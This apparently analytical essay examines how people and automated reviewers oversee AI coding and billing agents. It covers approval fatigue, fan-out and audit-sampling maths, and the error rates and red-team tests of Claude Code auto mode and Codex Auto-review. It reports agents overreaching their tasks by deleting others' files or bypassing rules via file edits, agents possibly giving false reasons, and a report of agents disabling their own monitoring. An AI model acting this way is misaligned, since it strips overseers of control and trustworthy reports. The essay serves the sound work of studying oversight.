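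Most of this growth doesn't bear directly on the argument, because each developer who starts using an agent adds both a source of requests and a person to answer them. The load on each person rises only if people run more agents each, or run them for longer. The 20 hours a week are therefore relevant, as are companies like ClickUp, which has more than two agents per employee.

The number of prompts also depends on the settings. If a company lets routine actions through without approval, ten agents can produce as few prompts as one. Yan tested a version of this in which 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information). These rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9.

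The people who wrote rules still blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% for those who reviewed each action individually. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the requests that followed. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan cannot say why this group approved more, and a session of 18 actions is too short to test fatigue. But the result is evidence against the idea that people will automatically review requests more carefully if they see fewer of them. Participants felt equally in control under every arrangement, so a company can learn little about how much control its staff have over their agents by asking whether they feel in control.

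### A reviewer with limited capacity

How much volume is too much? Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives a simple model of a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous request, and it depends on how many requests the person has reviewed so far:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − C))

The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a problem by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

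Suppose 30 agents each send 40 requests a day, for a total of 1,200. At 30 seconds per request, about the time people needed with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewing them all takes ten hours. Let C be 50, and assume the dangerous requests are spread evenly through the day. The first 50 reviews are perfect. Over the next 40, reliability falls steadily from 98% to 20%, making those reviews equivalent to 23.6 perfect ones. The remaining 1,110, at 20% reliability, are equivalent to 222. The total is 295.6 out of 1,200, so the reviewer catches about 25% of the dangerous requests.

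If a filter sends the reviewer only 60 requests, the reviewer again judges the first 50 perfectly and catches about 89% of the dangerous requests among the last ten. Reviewing all 60 takes half an hour and catches about 98% of the dangerous requests among them, but the reviewer never sees the requests the filter drops. If 12 of the day's requests were dangerous, a reviewer who saw every request would catch about three, so the filter has to include at least three of the 12 in its 60 to match that. A filter that picked at random would include fewer than one on average, and the company would catch fewer dangerous requests than it did without the filter.

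So a company gains from sending the reviewer fewer requests only if it has a reasonably good way to pick out the dangerous ones. In the model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five dangerous requests, so extra reviews still have some value in themselves. They do harm when safe requests fill the early part of the day and push dangerous ones to later, when the reviewer is tired. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions that were chosen to be hard to judge and scored for risk by software. With a capacity of 50, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the software sent 72% of all actions to the reviewer. Then 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

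This is a model, not a measurement of people, and Turan says that the shape of the curve and its numbers were chosen. The model doesn't let the reviewer recover during breaks. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is especially generous, and Turan calls the model optimistic for that reason. Data from the testers in Anthropic's study allow a rough correction. If a person blocks 17% of dangerous requests for the first 50 and 5% after that, the results look quite different.

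| | All 1,200 requests | 60 requests from a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time at 30 seconds each | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| Dangers caught among those reviewed, Turan's model | 25% | 98% |
| Dangers caught among those reviewed, using the testers' rates | 5.5% | 15% |

At the testers' rates, the smaller workload still nearly triples the catch rate, but the reviewer misses 85% of the dangers that the filter passes on. The figures for a working engineer who knows the system are probably between the last two rows, but nobody has measured them. A company that cuts the number of requests therefore also has to improve what each request contains and consider who receives it.

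These objections don't rule out asking a person about a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It conceded in its earlier post that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who really does check every action with care. Wang and colleagues are also right that only a user can answer some questions. The billing clerk could have said whether the company wanted to refund the customer. But an engineer needed to decide whether to switch off the second invoicing job, and an approval prompt on the clerk's screen would not have reached one.

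## Other roles for people: plans, exceptions and audits

People can oversee an agent without approving each action. They can review its plan before it starts, handle the exceptions it passes to them, watch it and interrupt if necessary, or audit its work afterwards. A plan reviewer is in the loop only at the start, and someone who handles exceptions is in the loop only for those cases. Someone who watches the agent is on the loop, and an auditor is neither in the loop nor on it.

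| Role | What the person must know | When they can still change the outcome | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a plan | What the task is for and what a sound way of doing it looks like | Before any action | The plan rests on a wrong assumption, or the agent departs from it |
| Handling exceptions | Enough about the case to take it up halfway through | Before the next action, if the agent has stopped | Nothing marks the case as an exception |
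| Watching and interrupting | What the agent is doing now and what normal work looks like | Before later actions, seldom before the current one | The person looks away, or the action is over in a second |
| Auditing | How the agent should have done the work and what it actually did | Only by reversing the action, or for next time | The auditor never sees the bad action, or checks the result and not the method |

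In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) name four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. But they find that the companies building agents concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a readable account of what the agent has done.

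Their evidence comes largely from a computational biology lab that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks. It shows in detail how oversight can fail, but not how often it does.

### Reviewing the plan

In plan review, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and a person accepts, edits or rejects them before work begins. One decision may then cover hundreds of tool calls. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent interface built around shared planning, says the extra effort reveals misunderstandings early and lets the user watch less closely later.

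A plan still has to go to someone who can judge it. The billing clerk could not have assessed the second invoicing job any better from a plan than from an approval prompt.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Many put a lot of work into planning so that they would have less to review afterwards. They split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately, and one wrote the crucial lines of code himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point. They also found it hard to know how much to specify, because an agent fills the gaps in a vague plan badly, but writing a fully detailed plan may take longer than doing the work.

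Passi and Singh use "steering" to mean both limits on an agent and guidance about the task, and the biologists they observed had the same difficulty with it. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose its own method, while a detailed one supplied so much of the method that the biologists wondered whether the agent was still doing the part they wanted to test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

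Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan is about the user's own goal and most people have a view on that. But the rejection rate, like the approval rate for permission prompts, does not measure how many errors users catch, because they can reject many plans and still approve the faulty ones. Anthropic does not report how many plans were faulty or how many of the faulty plans users rejected.

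Rejection rates also vary with the quality of the plans. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding system called HULA, in which engineers must approve a plan before the agent changes any files. The engineers approved 82% of plans, and their rejection rate is less than half that of Claude Code users. This difference does not show which group was more careful, because HULA's plans may have suited the engineers better.

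Approving a plan can also make people less careful later. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and judged the finished work partly by how good the plan had looked. *Waypoint* cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. It proposes keeping the approved plan next to evidence of what the agent did, so that the user can compare the two. This would show where the agent departed from the plan, but wouldn't help if the plan was wrong from the start.

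### Handling exceptions

A person who handles exceptions sees only the cases that the agent or its harness passes on. The trigger can be set by a fixed rule, such as one that passes on any payment above a certain amount. In Claude Code, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Sometimes the agent, rather than a person, carries out a triggered review. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent must review the results after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, and do a separate review when a tool fails. The user hears about a problem if the agent asks for clarification or mentions it in its report.

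Agents also stop when no fixed rule requires it. For its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 stops in Claude Code. The agent was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of them, clarifying a vague request in 13%, and asking for approval before an action in 11%. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic thinks this pattern suggests the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments.

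Exceptions are harder to handle when they don't look like exceptions. No tool failed and the request was clear, but the billing agent found two invoicing jobs where it expected one. It assumed the second job was the fault and carried on.

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows how much people depend on a visible sign of trouble. Participants readily saw that something was wrong when the agent's code failed the supplied checks. When the code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

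A visible failure may sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The evidence is thin, because those 11 tasks came from six people and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one. Still, it gives a company some reason to doubt that an occasional alarm will keep its staff alert for the rest of the day.

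### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved to "some form of active monitoring".

The figures can also be read less favorably. The Decoder describes these experienced users as intervening not much more often, and 91% of their turns still run without an interruption. Not every interruption is a correction, either. People gave missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If those shares hold for experienced users, they give context or corrections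 in about 3% of turns. They may also take on harder work, which would need more correction from anyone.

The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. This conflicts with Anthropic's account less than it seems to, since a user can interrupt an obviously stuck agent without having watched it. The developers had also split their tasks into small pieces, which left little to watch. When they caught a mistake midway, redirecting the agent often failed, and they had to stop it and restart it with a new prompt.

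An agent is harder to watch when it works for longer at a time. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a log for that long. Claude classified tool calls that Anthropic's customers made through their own software, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic's checks showed that Claude sometimes classified a human as involved when there was none.

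Passi and Singh consider live monitoring harder than auditing, because the person has to interpret the same amount of information under a deadline. They want agent builders to show people a few cues that would reveal a serious fault, rather than everything the agent does. Their example is a graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and a scientist can see at a glance if the lines don't follow that pattern.

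The same graph also shows that a good cue can miss a mistake. Of two programming languages the agent might use, one numbers its data from zero and the other from one. If the agent overlooks this, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the graph still looks right. For the billing agent, a live count of invoices sent would be a sensible cue, but it would show nothing about the annual invoices if they weren't due for another month.

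### How many agents one person can watch

Researchers who study robot operators have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level its neglect time. Interaction time is what a person needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can run:

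fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or six agents. While one agent works, the person can give each of the other five its 4 minutes.

Six agents is the maximum, because overseeing them would keep the person busy for the whole 24-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators' performance dropped significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy percent of 24 minutes is 16.8 minutes, which is enough for four agents.

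The formula also assumes that no two agents need attention at the same time. If six agents each need attention for a random 4 minutes in every 24, then when one needs it, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the other five does too (1 − (5/6)⁵). Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time. With 4 minutes of waiting, the formula gives 20 ÷ 8 + 1, or 3.5 agents.

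They count the delay before an operator notices that a vehicle needs help as waiting time, and in their simulation of people supervising four drones, this delay was the most harmful part. Waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, enough to reduce six agents to two. Even in a highly automated version, where operators managed by exception, capacity fell by 36%. A company whose staff handle only exceptions should therefore still expect them to lose track of what is going on.

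In practice, people seem to reach a limit. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots one user could operate. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding simulated robots beyond about eight made little difference in their study. Olsen and Wood thought the number would depend heavily on the task.

Several assumptions behind fan-out fit agents badly. A simple robot that meets an obstacle stops and waits, so neglecting it mostly wastes time. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep going, and it can delete a database in the first minute of a 20-minute period without attention. Fan-out therefore estimates how many agents a person can keep productive, which may be far more than the person can keep safe. The formula also treats the robots as identical, but a person who switches from a billing agent to a coding agent has to recall a different job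 each time.

Longer unattended runs don't necessarily help either, because neglect time and interaction time affect each other. If an agent works alone for 40 minutes instead of 20 but then needs eight minutes of review instead of four, the formula still gives six agents per person (40 ÷ 8 + 1).

### Auditing finished work

An auditor doesn't have to keep pace with the agent, so an audit can be more thorough than live monitoring if the logs are good enough to reconstruct what happened.

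An audit needs to check how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. In one of the lab's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the group's. The answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team found the fault only when it reviewed the agent's method. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

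Checking an agent's method takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents had to answer a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agent to explain itself would be quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

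No company can read every log at that rate, so auditors have to take samples. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad. The chance that a random sample of n actions contains at least one bad action is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This reaches 95% when n is 2,995, or roughly 3,000. A sample of 300 gives a 26% chance. At five minutes per action, checking 3,000 actions takes 250 hours, more than six working weeks for one person.

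If the auditor finds no bad actions among the 3,000, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is bad. Agents that take 50,000 actions a day could still take almost 50 bad ones in that time.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every bad action in the sample. If auditors caught only 39% of them, the rate at which participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed hidden defects, they would need a sample of about 7,600 actions. The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws each action separately. But auditors often need context to understand an action, so they will tend to read whole sessions, and 30 sessions of 100 actions are not equivalent to 3,000 separate draws. If all the bad actions fell in one session in 1,000, reading 30 sessions would give about a 3% chance of finding any.

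Random sampling is worst suited to catching rare disasters. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million actions, an auditor would need to check about three million actions, and the harm would already have happened by then.

Auditors can check far fewer actions if they look where harm is likely. If all the bad actions were among the 5% that involve payments or deletions, one in 50 of those would be bad, and a random sample of 149 from that group would be enough. This works only if the company chooses the right group. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's study, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a week could check every irreversible one by reading 800. That is far fewer than a random sample of all actions would require, and it covers the mistakes that nobody can undo. But that check would miss an agent that gave an analyst access to customers'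 home addresses, because someone can reverse that setting.

### Losing the skill to supervise

Plan reviewers and auditors both need to understand the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents gradually lose that understanding.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this idea as an irony of automation: as a machine takes over more of a job, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. Later research found that people who supervise reliable machines grow complacent, monitor less and find it harder to step in. The slow reactions of the drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation are an example of lost awareness.

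Applied to agents, the argument is that people who delegate their work get less practice at it, but are still needed for the rare and difficult cases, which take the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop, which can arise because developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next model's output may become more confident and easier to skim, and users will scrutinise it even less.

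The premise that skill matters has good support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so it did not make up for weaker programming skills.

The evidence that supervision erodes skill is weaker. One person interviewed before that experiment said "my coding skills are getting rusty" from having AI generate everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and reduced critical thinking among people who use AI, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. These people were using AI to do a task, which is not quite the same as supervising it. A convincing test would measure engineers' skills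 before and after a year of supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study. The works that support their case are also not fully independent of it, because Passi co-wrote their paper, the Data & Society report and the interview study.

The slogan also obscures the likely cause, which is that people lose skill when they no longer do the work. If so, an engineer who supervises agents in the morning and writes code in the afternoon should lose much less of it. One proposed remedy for this, from Mitchell and colleagues, is for companies to have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that somebody still understands it well enough to judge the agent. At the company with the billing agent, engineers would occasionally have to open the cloud account, and one of them might then remember what the second invoicing job is for.

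Other remedies deal with reviewers' attention. Reviewers can write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which makes it harder to simply accept the recommendation. The agent can submit each finished unit of work for review instead of asking at every step. Companies can rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, and avoid choosing reviewers who benefit when the work is approved.

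Companies can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. Because the company knows how many errors it planted, it can calculate the share caught, which it can't do from rejection and interruption rates alone. The study of 1,053 paid testers used the same principle. The planted errors must be harmless if approved. They must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will only get better at spotting the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. They also note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

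One of the three objections they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose, and nobody has measured that for people who supervise agents.

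Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem, and some of their own remedies are tools. But they point out that explanations can increase unjustified trust, and that no interface can give a worn-out reviewer a rest or put someone with the right expertise in the job.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making models do what people want. The reply is that this has not happened yet, that current rules require human oversight, and that training on users' ratings will only be as good as the users' judgement. The point about ratings applies less to methods that don't rely on users, such as an automated reviewer, which does not get tired or fall out of practice.

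## Software that reviews actions before they run

What an automated reviewer can catch depends on whether it applies fixed rules, relies on a model's judgement, or combines the two.

### Fixed rules and model-based reviewers

A fixed rule compares an action with a pattern and gives the same result every time. Suppose the company with the billing agent blocks every refund above $100. The rule will stop a $5,000 refund at any hour, whatever reason the agent gives. It will also let a $90 refund go to the wrong customer, because it only checks the amount.

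A model-based reviewer is a language model that receives the proposed action and some of the preceding context, then judges whether the user's request covers that action. It could block the $90 refund because the clerk had named a different customer, even though nobody had written a rule about names. But it may give different answers about the same action. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, submitted 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times. All 24 went beyond what the user was allowed to change, but the reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of them in the three runs.

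Fixed rules have a different weakness. An agent can often get the same result in a way that no rule covers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks such as clearing out old files. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the files that record the system's state instead. A fixed rule in Claude Code lets agents edit files inside a project without review, so 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the model-based reviewer.

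If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any code, the model-based reviewer treats that instruction as a reason to block attempts to publish. But the instruction exists only in the conversation and may be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a "deny" rule for a firm guarantee, because the harness enforces it even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

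### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with automated review, is the best-documented system of this kind. It uses both methods, in a fixed order:

1. The harness checks for a rule written by the user or the company. An "allow" rule normally lets the action run, a "deny" rule blocks it, and an "ask" rule puts the question to a person. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
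2. If no rule applies, actions on a safe list go ahead. The list covers reading files and editing most files in the project folder. It leaves out a few sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a second model for a fast check. This model answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
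4. If the fast check flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job.

By default, the reviewer blocks changes to shared infrastructure, releases to production, mass deletion in cloud storage, and sending sensitive data outside the company. A user can clear many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. Others remain even then, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

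The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The harness withholds the agent's own explanations because the agent might give a persuasive but false reason for an action, such as claiming that the user had already agreed to it. It also withholds the tools' output because an attacker could have planted instructions in a web page or file. This partly addresses Wang and colleagues' concern that planted instructions could mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

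Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs before settling on this one. The reviewer caught less overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

After repeated blocks, auto mode returns control to a person and resumes once they approve the waiting action. This safeguard requires someone to be present. In March 2026, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on blocks. According to the current documentation, such a run now continues, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

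If the billing agent ran under auto mode, the reviewer might well block the change to the second invoicing job as a change to shared infrastructure. It might instead treat the clerk's request to "fix the problem" as permission. The reviewer would not have the list of jobs the agent had retrieved, so it could not work out what the second job was for.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature called Auto-review, but it depends more on the sandbox. Actions that the sandbox permits run without review, and the reviewer handles only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals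 and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, describes a reviewer that gets much more information than Anthropic's.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the model-based reviewer | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| The agent's messages | Withheld | Provided, except for hidden reasoning |
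| What the tools return | Withheld | Provided in shortened form |
| Can the reviewer look things up? | No, though the harness adds a few facts | Yes, but it rarely does |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Withholding tool results from reviewers can lead them to approve improper actions. Yang and colleagues tested a common review procedure on agents that cancelled computing jobs by number. Even with clear rules about whose jobs the agent could cancel, the reviewers approved 60% of the improper cancellations, because a job's number doesn't show who owns it. When they also received the earlier tool results, they approved 4%.

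The benefit of these reviewers is harder to measure. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against those models was only 0.09% without a reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. OpenAI's Auto-review made a bigger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

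### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic's first published evaluation of auto mode included 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The reviewer blocked about 40 of them (0.4%), which Anthropic counts as false alarms. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, it missed about nine (17%).

Nine misses in 52 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate. The rate is also uncertain because Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to detect.

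In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, a user who asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change had not thereby agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. (People can also disagree about what an instruction permits.)

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The March figures also include error rates for the fast check alone, so we can calculate the effect of the slower check.

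| Per day | Fast check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions let through, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The slower check removes about 800 false blocks a day but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Anthropic accepts this tradeoff because it wants people to use auto mode instead of turning off all the checks. Many people probably wouldn't use auto mode if it produced 849 false blocks a day.

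Over 250 working days, about two missed actions a day add up to around 425 a year (confidence interval about 230 to 740). Without review, all 2,500 dangerous actions would run. The 40 false blocks do little harm if the agent finds another way to do the work, but because of them only about one block in six stops something dangerous. Someone who reads the list of blocked actions will mostly find harmless ones and may stop reading it, which is another form of approval fatigue.

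The figure of 10 dangerous actions a day is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If there were only one a day, the reviewer would let a dangerous action through about once every six days, but it would still wrongly block about 40 actions a day.

### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. It counted harm as serious if it scored seven or higher on a ten-point scale, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

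Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe and Anthropic's model graded every session correctly. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each cause serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the share is 6.3%. Agents in auto mode work for longer on their own, which may look suspicious more often. If the system therefore flags 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the share is only 2.4%.

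The percentages could instead understate how safe auto mode is, if the system flags fewer sessions in that mode. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged, but it gives neither.

Auto mode can look safer than it is if the safety system and the automated reviewer miss the same kinds of harm. The reviewer blocks the harm it detects, so the harm left in auto-mode sessions is mostly the kind that both miss, and the safety system doesn't flag those sessions. Manual sessions contain more of the harm that the safety system does detect and flag.

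The sample also includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Companies with sensitive systems, where an agent could do the most damage, may be less likely to agree.

### Testing by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode over two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, including with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

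Part of the improvement could come from fixing known cases, since Anthropic had already studied some of these attacks. The results on unseen attacks suggest that this isn't the main explanation. The reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on unseen attacks also started at 12%, it would have ended at about 7.8%, with 6% still missed (half of 12%) and about 1.8% newly missed (2% of the other 88%).

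The 7% does not show an improvement on the 17% from March, because Apollo wrote attacks, whereas the 52 earlier cases came from real agents trying too hard to be helpful. An attack that sends a password to a stranger may be easier to recognise than a well-meant deletion that goes slightly too far. OpenAI's figures have the same limitation, because its reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in a synthetic set.

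Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the products they are measuring. Anthropic chose Apollo and Trajectory Labs and decided which results to publish. It published some unflattering ones, including the 17% figure, but a company choosing a reviewer should also consider tests that no vendor commissioned.

Miss rates were far higher in those tests. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but its limits were not, such as a request to delete old files that didn't specify whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far (95% interval, 73.8% to 87.4%). That figure includes the file edits that skipped the model-based reviewer. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

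In November 2026 Yang and colleagues used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went too far. They blocked these actions and legitimate ones at rates too similar for the test to distinguish, so there was no clear sign that review helped on these tasks.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they made their tasks vague on purpose. Anthropic's employees may give clearer instructions, or their agents may rarely come near another person's files. A company can expect a miss rate closer to Anthropic's when its instructions say what the agent may change, and a much higher one when they don't. The billing clerk's request to find out why a customer was charged twice and fix the problem is similarly vague.

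### Shared blind spots

An agent and its reviewer can both be wrong for the same reason, in which case a second check adds much less protection than it seems to. Two reviewers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions will both miss about 3% (0.17 × 0.17) if their errors are independent, but 17% if they always miss the same actions.

Sometimes the agent and the reviewer are both missing the same fact. Of the 143 overreaching actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a rule that was not in the user's request or in anything the tools had returned. The agent deleted a colleague's files because nobody had told it not to, and the reviewer approved the deletion for the same reason. Calling this a failure of judgement seems harsh, although a careful person might have stopped to ask.

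Stronger models did not reliably fix this. When Yang and colleagues replaced the reviewer in Codex with a stronger model, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and in Qwen Code they rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the slower check, and the harness treats no answer as a block. A company could also choose a reviewer from a different developer in the hope that it would make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested nine models from several developers using the same procedure, and the model that best distinguished overreaching actions from legitimate ones still missed 29% of the overreaching actions and blocked 30% of the legitimate ones.

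A reviewer may also lack information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The command runs instructions stored in a separate file, which delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code in another. A reviewer that receives only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

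They built a set of 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same user request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, then gives a reviewer a short report of what changed. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper, harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless versions. They ran both reviewers on an OpenAI model, so the test compares the two designs and doesn't measure the reviewer that Anthropic's customers use. They also had a reason to pick tasks that suit Caper.

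Caper would not have helped much with the billing agent. A trial run is safe only if the software can throw away its effects, so Caper cuts the sealed copy off from the network. The agent changed an account at the cloud provider and emailed the payment processor, and neither action can be tried on a copy inside the company.

Review also does little to stop an agent that hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

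### Who writes the policy

Yang and colleagues supplied the missing rules by adding one statement to each request. The statement specified which objects the agent could change, for example only those in the test area that belonged to the user and to one project. The table shows how each product's reviewer then handled the same recorded actions.

| Reviewer | Overreaching actions approved, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
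|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

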